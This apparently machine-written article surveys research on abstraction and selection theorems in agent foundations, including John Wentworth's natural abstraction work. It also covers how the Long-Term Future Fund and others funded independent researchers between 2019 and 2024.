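# Independent researchers, fellowships and small grants behind alignment research on abstraction since 2019

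## Background: abstraction, selection theorems and the work begun at MIRI

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and world models are. Its purpose is AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which closed its agent foundations team in 2024. From about 2019, the field's focus shifted from self-reference and decision theory to abstraction, meaning how a short summary can stand in for a complicated system, and to which kinds of agent evolution, training or a market tend to produce.

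Most of the people behind this shift worked outside MIRI. They lived on small grants, published on open forums such as LessWrong, and trained successors in fellowships that lasted a few months. This way of funding and teaching research may also have decided which questions became central, but judging that requires some knowledge of the questions themselves.

### MIRI's programme before 2019

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's early agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that nobody should trust a smarter-than-human system based on tests alone, and that its builders would also need a formal account of what problem the system solves and why it solves it. Their model was computer chess, where Claude Shannon had described an idealised player in 1950 in terms of game trees and backtracking. No computer can build the full tree,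 but the description defines "good move" exactly, and practical heuristics can be understood as approximations to it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for agents in general.

Three of the topics MIRI's researchers studied concerned reasoning. Decision theory is about how an ideal agent should choose. Logical uncertainty is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner with limited time cannot yet settle. Vingean reflection is about how an agent could justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The researchers often approached reflection through "tiling agents", which build copies or successors of themselves. They modelled these agents as proof systems that prove statements about other proof systems.

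Another topic was realistic world-models. The usual ideal agent in the theory was AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI receives observations from an environment, acts on it, and learns to maximise its reward in any environment that a computer could simulate. It sits outside that environment, whereas a real agent is a small part of its world and runs on that world's physics. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which came out of MIRI, calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" and lists the problems with this model. The agent has to be larger than the world it models, and it has no good way to reason about itself because the theory treats it as made of something different from everything else.

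The 2014 agenda's long list of open problems included one that, in hindsight, seems to anticipate the later work. Suppose a system has the goal of producing as much diamond as possible, and its designers have defined diamond exactly, as an arrangement of atoms. The system's model of the world might be any computer program that predicts its observations. That program might model quantum fields and have no variable for atoms, so it would be unclear which part of its state counts as diamond. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification. They noted that human goals are harder still, since people want things like money or flourishing lives, which have no definition in terms of atoms.

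### Abstraction and the gas in a box

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did the most to make abstraction a higher priority. Independent researchers in this field set their own research agendas and live on grants, without an employer. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant far away from that system.

His standard example, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is a gas, modeled as tiny balls that bounce around a sealed box without losing energy. A complete description would give the position and velocity of every ball. Suppose someone measures all of these at the start to ten decimal places. Every collision magnifies small differences, so after a while the balls' positions depend on the eleventh digit of the starting values, then the twentieth, then the hundredth. Nobody measured those digits, so predictions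 of the balls' positions gradually become guesses.

The total energy behaves differently because collisions move energy between balls without changing the sum. A small error in the initial measurement of the total therefore stays small. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay constant. These three quantities are all that an observer can still predict long afterwards. They also appear in the ideal gas law, with temperature in place of energy, and scientists found that law without any theory of abstraction.

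A later LessWrong post, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, draws a consequence for alignment. A superintelligence also measures with finite precision, so if the bouncing-ball model describes a gas well, a superintelligence would track the same conserved quantities as a human physicist and make the same predictions.

A calculation in the post also suggests why the list of survivors is so short. It uses a function chosen at random from all those with a million input bits and one output bit. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits is left with $2^{50}$ possible inputs. The outputs for those inputs are independent coin flips, so almost exactly half are 1, and the best available estimate of the output typically differs from one half by about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Functions whose output stays predictable when a few details are missing are therefore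 rare.

Classical mechanics preserves information, as a commenter on *A Primer on Chaos* pointed out, so the usual phrase that chaos "wipes out" the details is a little loose. What an observer knew at the start remains true, but it becomes knowledge that the system lies somewhere along extremely fine threads in the space of possible states, which nobody can act on. Whether a detail counts as lost therefore depends partly on the instruments available.

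"Far away" can mean distant in space or time, but Wentworth's general version uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. He draws layers around the system so that any influence on the outside has to pass through each layer in turn. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described his telephone theorem: in the limit of many layers, the only information that gets through is what passes from layer to layer almost perfectly intact. The host, Daniel Filan, asked about a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and something else in another. Wentworth accepted that the abstraction then depends on the direction in which one draws the layers.

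### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different minds studying the same world will converge on largely the same abstractions. If it is true, ontology identification gets much easier, because an AI system's model would already contain something close to the human concepts that people's goals refer to. Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts:

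- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds everything relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He regarded the first two as empirical. He expected convergence to be largely a matter for theorems, with experiments to show which theorems to look for. In 2021 he thought even the tools for a test were missing, and he proposed to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take an environment and return its abstractions in a standard form.

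The gas is good evidence for abstractability in one system, but much weaker evidence for human-compatibility, since physicists chose to study gases partly because a few numbers describe them. To support human-compatibility, Wentworth pointed to the way children learn words. In the AXRP interview he imagined learning "apple" by elimination from images of about a million bits. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort such images into apples and non-apples, and picking out one of them would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of possible meanings, and since adults and babies understand each other, their lists must overlap. This is a strong argument that humans share a stock of candidate concepts, but a weaker one about AI systems, because humans also share a brain design.

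Wentworth himself raised a problem for convergence. A system could scramble all its inputs, work on the scrambled version, and unscramble the result. It would perform perfectly, but nobody looking inside would find a recognisable concept, so good performance alone does not force a mind to use natural abstractions. Wentworth expected convergence to depend also on how evolution and machine learning search for solutions, though he had no proof of this at the time. They tend to find solutions that survive small changes to the solution's parameters or surroundings, and a scrambling scheme looks fragile under such changes.

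### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later made the idea more precise. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be observable parts of the world, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable, one that a model uses to explain the observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines $\Lambda$ as a natural latent over those parts if it satisfies two conditions.

Mediation:

$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j \mid \Lambda]$$

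Once $\Lambda$ is known, the parts are independent, so looking at one of them gives no further help in predicting another.

Redundancy:

$$\Lambda = f_j(X_j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Each part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Exact cases are rare, so an approximate version requires only that $H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \epsilon$, where $H$ is entropy. This means that little uncertainty about $\Lambda$ remains after examining any single part.

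Temperature is the standard example. Let the $X_j$ be the detailed molecular states of several well-separated chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium. All the chunks have the same temperature, and anyone can work it out from a single chunk, which gives redundancy. Given the temperature, the molecular motions in one chunk provide no information about those in another, which gives mediation.

Variables that pass only one test are easy to find. Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are independent once the bias is known, but a single roll does not reveal the bias. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is visible in any small patch of its frame, but knowing the colour does not make neighbouring patches independent, because they also share other features, such as lighting.

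Some sets of variables have no natural latent, because the conditions are strict. With two parts, redundancy requires that $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, so some feature of one part must always agree with some feature of the other. Mediation requires that this shared feature account for everything the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell proved in 2025 that when two agents make the same predictions, natural latents are exactly the variables that one agent can be sure of expressing in the other's terms.

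### Selection theorems

Wentworth's work on abstraction concerned the structure of the world, and the second half of his programme concerned the agents that arise in it. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) defined a selection theorem as a result about "what agent type signatures will be selected for" in some broad class of environments. He borrowed "type signature" from programming, where it means the kinds of input and output a function has. An agent's type signature covers its components, what passes between them, and how they correspond to the underlying physical system. "A utility function over states of the world, plus a probability distribution" is one candidate. The selection process can be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market in which bad traders go bankrupt.

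The best-known examples are the coherence theorems, an older family of results in decision theory. Roughly, they show that if no other strategy does better than an agent's own in every situation, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorems don't involve selection, so connecting them to it takes a further argument. An agent with a dominated strategy wastes resources, so a selection process that can find the better strategy should replace the dominated one.

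*Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) also lists the Kelly criterion, which needs no extra step. Traders make a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth on each. With probability 1, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth grow it fastest in the long run. A trader who maximises expected wealth will stake everything on each favourable bet and be ruined by the first loss. The result predicts who will own most of the market after enough rounds, but gives nobody a reason to value the logarithm of money.

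*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an explanatory post written for a student contest, points out that the coherence theorems assume a measurable resource, such as money, which nature does not supply at the basic level. "Reproductive fitness" is a label that biologists apply afterwards. A reader who posts as DragonGod raised a more basic worry in a long and otherwise enthusiastic review under Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*. Large language models before any fine-tuning are powerful products of selection but do not look much like agents, so theorems about agents might miss the systems that matter. DragonGod wanted theorems about whatever optimisation produces, whether or not it is an agent.

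### An agent with no single utility function

One of Wentworth's early results shows what a selection theorem can deliver and how it can go wrong. It concerns an agent that will not trade A for B when it holds A, and will not trade B for A when it holds B. With only two options, the agent might still have a utility function, because it could value A and B equally and dislike the bother of swapping. That explanation no longer works when there is a third option.

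*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and Lorell, gives an example in which John and David share a pizza. Someone offers to swap it for another, and they accept only if neither objects. The original example has five toppings, but three are enough here. John and David value them as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

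John and David will always swap mushroom for pepperoni, since both gain. They will not swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David objects. They also will not swap between anchovy and pepperoni, since David blocks one direction and John the other. Two utility functions and a veto describe this behaviour exactly, but a single utility function $u$ cannot. If it could, refusal in both directions would mean equal utility, so $u(\text{mushroom}) = u(\text{anchovy}) = u(\text{pepperoni})$. But the pair always takes pepperoni over mushroom, which requires $u(\text{pepperoni}) > u(\text{mushroom})$.

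Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) generalises this. Any agent with finitely many options and no circular preferences can be represented as a committee of utility maximisers, or subagents, that must agree unanimously to every change. He argued for this only in the case without uncertainty and left the version with probabilities as a conjecture.

He had financial markets in mind. In his AXRP interview he described a market whose traders together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The price at which they will then exchange one for the other depends on how they got there, because some routes enrich the traders who like Apple and others enrich those who like Google. You cannot reliably extract money from such a market, yet it has no single utility function, which economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent.

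In 2019 Wentworth also claimed that an agent like this need not follow a dominated strategy. He has since withdrawn the claim, and credits Nate Soares of MIRI with changing his mind. Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy with one probability, and David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with another. If they choose the two probabilities well, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which they both prefer. A committee that can make such contracts has a reason to become a single utility maximiser.

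The new argument also has gaps. It assumes that the two hold the same beliefs about future offers and can bind themselves in advance. An agent can also avoid dominated outcomes without completing its preferences if it follows a different rule for choosing across a sequence of offers. So the pizza example still describes how some agents choose, and the dispute is over whether such agents would persist under selection.

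Soares had raised his objection more than a year before the correction, but neither he nor Wentworth developed it because it did not seem a priority. Then Elliott Thornley entered a prize contest, the AI Alignment Awards, with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to build an AI system that does not resist being shut down. His entry made the question urgent enough for Wentworth and Lorell to write out the argument.

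### Wentworth's route into the field

Wentworth described his path in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He never went to graduate school, though he thought his undergraduate courses were a lot like a doctoral programme. He worked as a data scientist, wrote on LessWrong in his spare time, and left his job in late 2018. He tried several things over the following year before settling on alignment and the theory of agency, and he received his first grant in late 2019.

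Wentworth's questions came from outside computer science. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and pursuing food, and in a sense it does. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. But the biologists' equations contain no term for a goal or a belief. Wentworth wanted mathematics that could derive the goal from the chemistry, and do the same for markets and neural networks.

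This put him at odds with MIRI's approach. In *The Plan* (2021) he complained that MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI with certain guarantees, when the better question was how agents work in general. He gave the example of tiling agents, which copy themselves. He thought they were the obvious starting point for a model of evolution, which could be checked against real organisms, and that nobody with that aim would begin with proof systems. He added that MIRI's researchers varied widely, that they had recently moved in his direction, and that MIRI was still the best organisation for this kind of work.

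He put abstraction first because much else depended on it. Calling a bacterium or part of a neural network an agent requires specifying where the agent ends and its environment begins, and physics does not define that boundary. Selection theorems came next in his plan.

None of this work came with a salary or a department. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes grants to individuals and small projects, paid for the abstraction project that Wentworth announced in 2021. The new work was also supported by grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly of Jaan Tallinn's money. Posting plans on open forums also helped researchers, because readers could criticise the plans, join them or fund them. Mentorship came largely through MATS, a fellowship that places new alignment researchers with mentors for some months. Research camps and small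 groups took in people the fellowship did not reach.

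## Grants to individuals from the Long-Term Future Fund

John Wentworth's first grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in November 2019. The fund was small then. Asya Bergal, who became a fund manager in June 2020 and later chaired the fund, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the long term future fund* that its five managers ran three rounds a year, each time choosing among about 50 applications and giving away about $450,000. In a public Q&A that December, the fund described all five managers as volunteers. Their decisions could determine whether a researcher without an employer was able to continue for another year.

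### From application to payment

For its first grant round of 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) took applications for about a month, then reopened for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The fund's managers voted independently and also reached a consensus through discussion. They then sent their recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund at the time, which ran its own checks on each one.

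*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes the more formal procedure that the Long-Term Future Fund had adopted by 2023. One manager, the "principal investigator", reads each application closely, often interviews the applicant, and may read earlier work, call references or ask an outside expert. The investigator then scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold, which was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and stood at 2.9 in 2023. *Our grantmaking process* describes a sister fund, run by the same team, that also conducts a due-diligence review after approval.

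Small changes in the threshold can decide whether an application is funded. If three managers score an application 5, 2 and 1, the average is about 2.67, so the fund makes the grant at a threshold of 2.5 but not at 2.9. The result also depends a good deal on who the investigator is, because the other managers don't have to score.

In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) write that the fund's managers tend to favour a grant when one of them is very excited about it and the others are neutral. They expect much of the fund's value to come from a few big successes, and they think one manager's excitement is a better sign of these than mild approval from everyone. Their example is a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs websites for people new to AI safety. The investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers examined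 it in detail and doubted that it was good enough, and some managers worried that the group was taking on too many projects. The managers approved the grant in a vote.

In agent foundations, a fund probably has to make some grants without everyone's agreement, because researchers disagree about which questions even make sense. A fund that waited for consensus would seldom pay for anything unusual. Making grants this way gives the tastes of individual managers a lot of influence.

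The managers also often know the applicants, because the field is small. The Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021) records several cases in which a manager stepped aside from a decision. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager that round, did not vote on funding for Adam Shimi, a researcher he was working with. Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka took no part in the decision on $5,280 for AXRP, the podcast that later interviewed Wentworth. For one anonymous grant, the managers asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI for an outside opinion, and he thought it looked "pretty solid".

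When a manager wants to fund someone, they compare the applicant's proposed budget with what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry. A common rule, especially for newcomers without a track record, is to offer about 70% of the industry salary. The managers worry that a much lower offer would send good researchers to technology companies, while a full industry salary might attract people who mainly want a job without a boss. The grants are worth somewhat less than this comparison suggests, because grantees have to find their own health insurance and office.

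In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, Gleave, one of the fund's managers, put a price on researchers' time, which managers rarely do publicly. He was considering extra money for doctoral students, who could use it to spend less time on chores and side jobs. He would be very excited to buy an additional hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time for $50, weakly in favour of paying $100, and inclined against paying $200. He said these figures could easily be four times higher or lower for a particular candidate, so assessing the person matters far more than the general figures.

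The last step is a public report. The fund shows each grantee the draft before publishing it, and people who find publicity awkward can ask for anonymity or for a referral to a private donor, though most don't. Of the 141 grants that Linchuan Zhang and colleagues reported, 25 appeared without the recipient's name, and another 13 grantees asked for no public report. Zhang, the main author, had turned slightly against anonymous grants by then because he suspected that some people asked for one only because a public funding source is inconvenient.

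These reports are unusually frank, so they are good evidence of the managers' reasons for their decisions. They are much weaker evidence about the alternatives, because the fund does not normally publish rejected applications.

### What an applicant had to do

Wentworth described the same process from an applicant's perspective in late 2021, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and a decision typically came back in about a month. The fund reported a similar median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023.

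The single day is a little misleading, because a lot of unpaid preparation comes first. A newcomer has to read what others have tried, choose a strategy, publish some posts about it and perhaps change course after criticism. Wentworth guessed that this would take a few months for someone who started with roughly his 2018 knowledge and already knew they wanted to enter the field. His own route was less direct and took about a year.

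Wentworth thought the most common mistake was having no idea how one's work would help. He recommended that applicants name the most important problems in alignment and explain how they would solve them. He named these two questions after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who would ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were and, a week or so later, which important problems they were working on. Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who could give clear answers got paid. He said this was only a guess, and nobody at the LTFF had endorsed it.

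He also passed on a rough model that he credited to Habryka. To get a grant for alignment research, someone usually needs one of the following:

- an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy for working on it;
- a reference from someone the fund managers know and trust, which generally means an established alignment researcher;
- visible writing online, such as LessWrong posts and comments, that shows the same understanding and strategy.

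Wentworth thought convincing applications were rare. One reason was that people wrote to the fund as they would to an academic committee, when Habryka wished they would "just pretend they're writing me an email" about their plans. Wentworth therefore expected most newcomers to get funded through their online writing. Posts also make the other two routes easier over time, because some readers may become referees and the writer learns from the comments how to explain the idea.

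The fund is very open compared with a university, and it doesn't require a doctorate. Applicants' odds were also good when Wentworth wrote. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 54% for the second half of 2021, excluding applications that the managers rejected at first sight. On the same measure, Zhang and colleagues reported 24% from May 2023 to March 2024.

But the referees, the readers of the posts and the people scoring the applications all belong to one community. They talk to each other and share a vocabulary that an outsider has to learn before they can easily judge the work. Wentworth recommended reading enough of the field's jargon to explain new ideas in familiar terms, and he noted that making contacts takes longer for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He did not think applicants had to take a particular side in the field's arguments, and he thought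 the fund managers cared more about whether the work had a plausible path to being useful.

### Wentworth's grants

The fund's managers approved at least five grants for Wentworth between 2019 and early 2024.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency | LTFF |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | LTFF |
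| Late 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research | A private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | A year of research on applications of natural abstraction | LTFF |
| January 2024 | $200,000 | A year of research on natural abstractions, with products as a source of feedback | LTFF |

Habryka (2019) explained the first grant in a single paragraph, in a report he kept short for lack of time. Wentworth had just attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, where he proposed some research directions that excited MIRI researchers. Several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. He was also posting his ideas regularly on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for alignment research, where leading researchers engaged with them in detail. Habryka called this engagement one of the main reasons for the grant. Wentworth had both a reference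 and visible work, in terms of the model he later described.

In the same round, Daniel Demski also received $30,000 for independent research on agent foundations. He too had attended MIRI's summer programme, and people he had worked with at MIRI vouched for him. But his main project was a paper on the foundations of decision theory, which belonged to MIRI's older research programme. Habryka gave similar reasons for both grants and didn't argue in either write-up that one subject deserved priority over the other. Two grants can't prove much, but they suggest that in 2019 the fund was backing people whom trusted researchers recommended and left the choice of subject to them.

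The Long-Term Future Fund explained its 2021 grant of $35,000 much more fully. Of the six fund managers that round, including guests, four gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Hubinger, who wrote up the case, was enthusiastic about the project itself because he thought that understanding abstraction would help researchers see how AI models work internally. His favourite among Wentworth's posts was *Alignment By Default*, which argues that a trained model might pick up human-like concepts and so turn out aligned without special effort. Hubinger did not expect the new work to change his own mind much on that question, but he thought it was pointed in the right direction because the answer mattered so much for strategy.

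The $50,000 grant does not count as LTFF money. Bergal and colleagues list it under Wentworth's name as a six-month salary for general research. Hubinger evaluated this application too, and considered Wentworth experienced enough for completely open-ended work. The managers referred the application to a private funder because "general research" might have included things that a charity could not pay for, but they intended to make such grants through the fund in future.

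Together with the $35,000 from April, this comes to $85,000, close to the $90,000 that Wentworth expected to make in 2021. The match may be partly coincidence, since the six months could have run into 2022 and he may have had other income. Still, most of his income that year seems to have depended on the judgement of one small group of managers, even though less than half of the money came from the fund itself.

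The managers also began paying people to work with him. In the same round, Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka had little information about Eziz, but he thought having more people work with Wentworth was a good bet. In September 2022, the fund gave $26,342 to David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi for work on modularity, the division of a system into separate parts. The grant's description calls modularity a subproblem of selection theorems.

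The grant of late 2021 was worth $100,000 a year, and the next two were worth $180,000 and $200,000. The managers used their 70% rule mainly for newcomers, but if they applied it to the $180,000 grant, they thought Wentworth could have earned about $257,000 in industry. The grant of January 2024 was the largest to any named individual in the report that covers it.

The fund published less of its reasoning for the larger grants to Wentworth. Habryka explained the $30,000 grant in a paragraph and Hubinger explained the $35,000 grant in a short essay, but the two large grants have only a line or two each, describing the work. The managers had far more applications by then, and Bergal and colleagues had already warned that most future grants would get one-sentence summaries. The best public explanation of why the fund backed Wentworth is therefore Hubinger's, and readers can only guess that the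 reasons for the next $380,000 were similar.

### The argument for "a sort of tenure"

Hubinger's main argument for funding Wentworth did not depend on the project. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report that he would have supported Wentworth even if the proposal had not interested him. He argued that researchers who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable pursuing what excites them even when others don't see the point.

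Hubinger used the same argument elsewhere in the report for Michael Cohen, who had designed a theoretical agent that behaves cautiously in unfamiliar situations. David Reber requested $3,273 to build a demonstration with Cohen. Hubinger suspected that the design's guarantees would fail in deep learning, where builders have little control over what kind of agent they get, but he recommended the grant partly because Cohen had earned some trust. Habryka reasoned similarly about David Manheim, who received $80,000 for a group project on the structure of AI risk. In an earlier round, Habryka had written that he was not excited about Manheim's proposal but trusted Manheim's sense of what was worth doing. He added that he would become fairly hesitant if Manheim stopped taking part in public discussion.

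There is a good case for this policy in a young field. If nobody knows which approach will work, a funder's opinion of a proposal is poor evidence, and a researcher's past work is probably better. Judging each project separately would also push applicants to propose whatever the managers already believed in. Wentworth's long agenda would have been hard to justify as a series of six-month projects.

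Unlike a tenured professor, who keeps the salary even after annoying the colleagues who granted tenure, Wentworth had to apply again each time to a fund whose standards and income could change. A policy that rewards past work also does nothing for people who have none yet. The managers partly addressed this by applying a lower standard to small requests. They gave $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom none of them knew well, to write about how altruism evolved in humans.

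The fund also had to judge past work, and in agent foundations it relied partly on people at MIRI to do so. Hubinger, who worked at MIRI himself, supported his opinion of Wentworth by citing Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, the MIRI researchers behind *Embedded Agency*. Both were very positive about Wentworth's work and wanted it to continue. Hubinger thought MIRI's researchers were a good group to ask about the quality of agent foundations research. Together with the summer programme and the MIRI researchers' interest in 2019, this means that people at MIRI helped Wentworth get funding both times the fund gave detailed reasons. MIRI did not employ Wentworth, but his income still depended partly on what its staff thought of him.

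It's hard to see who else the managers could have asked. The field had no journals of its own and few academics, and the people who understood the problems best were mostly at MIRI or had learned from it. But these experts may fail to recognise good work that starts from different assumptions. A researcher whom MIRI's people considered confused would have struggled to find a referee. The fund seldom describes its rejections, so we can't tell how often this happened.

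Wentworth's grants depended on MIRI's approval only to a limited extent. Hubinger was the only one of the six managers in 2021 who worked at MIRI, so at least three of the four top scores came from people outside it. MIRI's approval also did not require agreement, since Wentworth received his largest grants after criticising its approach in *The Plan*.

### The managers' doubts about working alone

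The fund's managers had reservations about independent research. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, Gleave said he set a fairly high bar for long periods of it because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He nevertheless recommended $60,000 for Shimi, who had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and wanted a year to work on alignment. Gleave thought the doctorate meant that Shimi could make progress without much supervision, and that about an hour a week of informal mentorship from Hubinger would provide accountability and another point of view. He was also reassured that Shimi eventually wanted a job at an organisation. Shimi was having trouble finding one during the pandemic, and the grant could provide support in the meantime.

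Daniel Eth, another guest manager, went into more detail because he was considering a third grant to Tegan McCaslin. She had used earlier LTFF money to compare bird and primate brains, and to compare biological evolution with deep learning as ways of producing intelligence. Eth thought the questions were valuable and that few academics would study them. He recommended $80,401, but he was not sure that working independently suited her best, and he explained his concerns partly to help other researchers in her position.

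Eth's biggest worry was that people who work alone for a long time can lose touch with what the rest of their field needs and produce almost nothing of value. He saw no sign of this in McCaslin's case. Independent researchers also get little feedback, so their projects can go wrong unnoticed and their skills may stop improving. Even good work may find few readers, because no organisation passes it around. Eth thought McCaslin's research had already received less attention than it deserved for this reason.

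He suggested that she share more unfinished work, and more widely. She was already showing drafts to some senior researchers, but posting them on a public forum would bring more criticism and let more people know what she was doing. He also thought independent researchers needed to promote their results more actively.

Wentworth was already doing most of this, which may be why Hubinger's case for him in the same report doesn't mention any of these risks. He posted constantly, and senior people replied. He also seems to have taken the problem of feedback seriously from the start. In 2019 he proposed building the theory using real-world systems "for a tight feedback loop", and in the proposal the fund accepted in January 2024, he planned to use products for a similar purpose. He may still have lacked a good way to check the theory against the world after four years, or he may have considered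 such checks a permanent part of the job. Forum comments can show that an argument is unclear or mistaken, but not whether real minds use natural abstractions.

The managers also continued to prefer organisations. In 2023 one of them recommended $50,000 for an independent researcher studying the inner workings of small AI models, but urged him to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations, where the manager thought people generally got more done. Those jobs were scarce, so the grant was partly a second-best option for a promising person who might not get one.

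Eth's remedy also works better for people whom others already want to read. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth warned newcomers that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, because there are too many to read and explaining what is wrong with one takes a lot of work. A beginner with a mistaken idea is therefore likely to hear nothing, and can easily take the silence to mean there was no mistake. Wentworth advised writing to people directly to ask what they think, because they are much more likely to answer.

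## What happened when funding tightened, 2022 to 2026

Until 2023, the people who ran AI safety funds mostly complained about a shortage of good applicants. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for several years that they could pay for everything they found promising and still have money left over. Then, within a month or two, they ran short of money. He was relying mostly on word of mouth, but the funds in difficulty included the LTFF, which was paying him at the time.

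### FTX and the shortage of 2023

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose owners had become major donors to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its money had drawn people into the field who still needed an income after the money disappeared. A commenter under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* thought this influx was the main reason several later grant rounds were overwhelmed with applications. Organisations trying to replace lost FTX money added to the demand for grants.

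The LTFF raised its threshold for approving a grant from 2.0 to 2.5 that November, and to 2.9 in the summer of 2023. In August 2023 its parent organisation, EA Funds (2023), appealed to the public for donations. The fund wanted to give away $1 million a month for six months and contribute $200,000 to running costs, so it needed $6.2 million. It expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had promised to add two dollars for each dollar donated, which would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave the fund $4.1 million short.

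The matching offer was part of the problem. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 but no longer guaranteed a fixed amount, partly because both organisations wanted to be more independent of each other. Donations from everyone else had also fallen, which EA Funds blamed largely on FTX and a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Linchuan Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. But $3.3 million over six months is $550,000 a month, which is why *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) still gives a gap of $450,000 a month. EA Funds announced that donors had used up Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match by 21 December.

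The funding shortage affected applicants more than the FTX bankruptcy itself did. The LTFF's acceptance rate fell from 54% to 24%, with most of the drop coming after April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a rate of 50% for the sixteen months up to then, which include the FTX collapse. The managers thought applications had improved in the meantime, so the drop probably understates how much harder it became for an equally good applicant to get a grant.

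To show donors what extra money would buy, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers combined real applications into invented ones. One invented applicant has a doctorate in computer science and wants $85,000 for a year to move into agent foundations. The fund would have supported this person at the old threshold of 2.0, but not at 2.5 or 2.9. The applicant had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety and had little to show for it, so this example doesn't show that the managers had turned against theory. Another applicant, a highly recommended theoretical computer scientist who would also work independently, wants $55,000 to study how advanced models fail. The managers would have funded that application even with only $100,000 to spend in six months.

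Zhang also described a common borderline case, in which a recent graduate of a leading university wants six to twelve months' pay for a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers. The fund would typically have approved such an application before November 2022 and rejected it afterwards. Habryka noted that many participants in SERI MATS, as the MATS fellowship was then called, were applying for money to continue research they had begun there. He thought these applications were better than usual and needed quick answers, but they came when the fund was least able to pay.

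There is no sign that the shortage hurt Wentworth. He received his largest LTFF grant, $200,000, soon after the matching money ran out. A higher threshold matters most to applicants the managers can't yet judge, and by then they had known his work for more than four years.

### MIRI ends its team

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024, but not because it was short of money. It expected to end that year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, and it had begun scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, well before the FTX collapse.

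MIRI explained the decision in its newsletter. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up the team and backed it inside the organisation. As AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results in time and moved on to other priorities. MIRI as a whole now wanted to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

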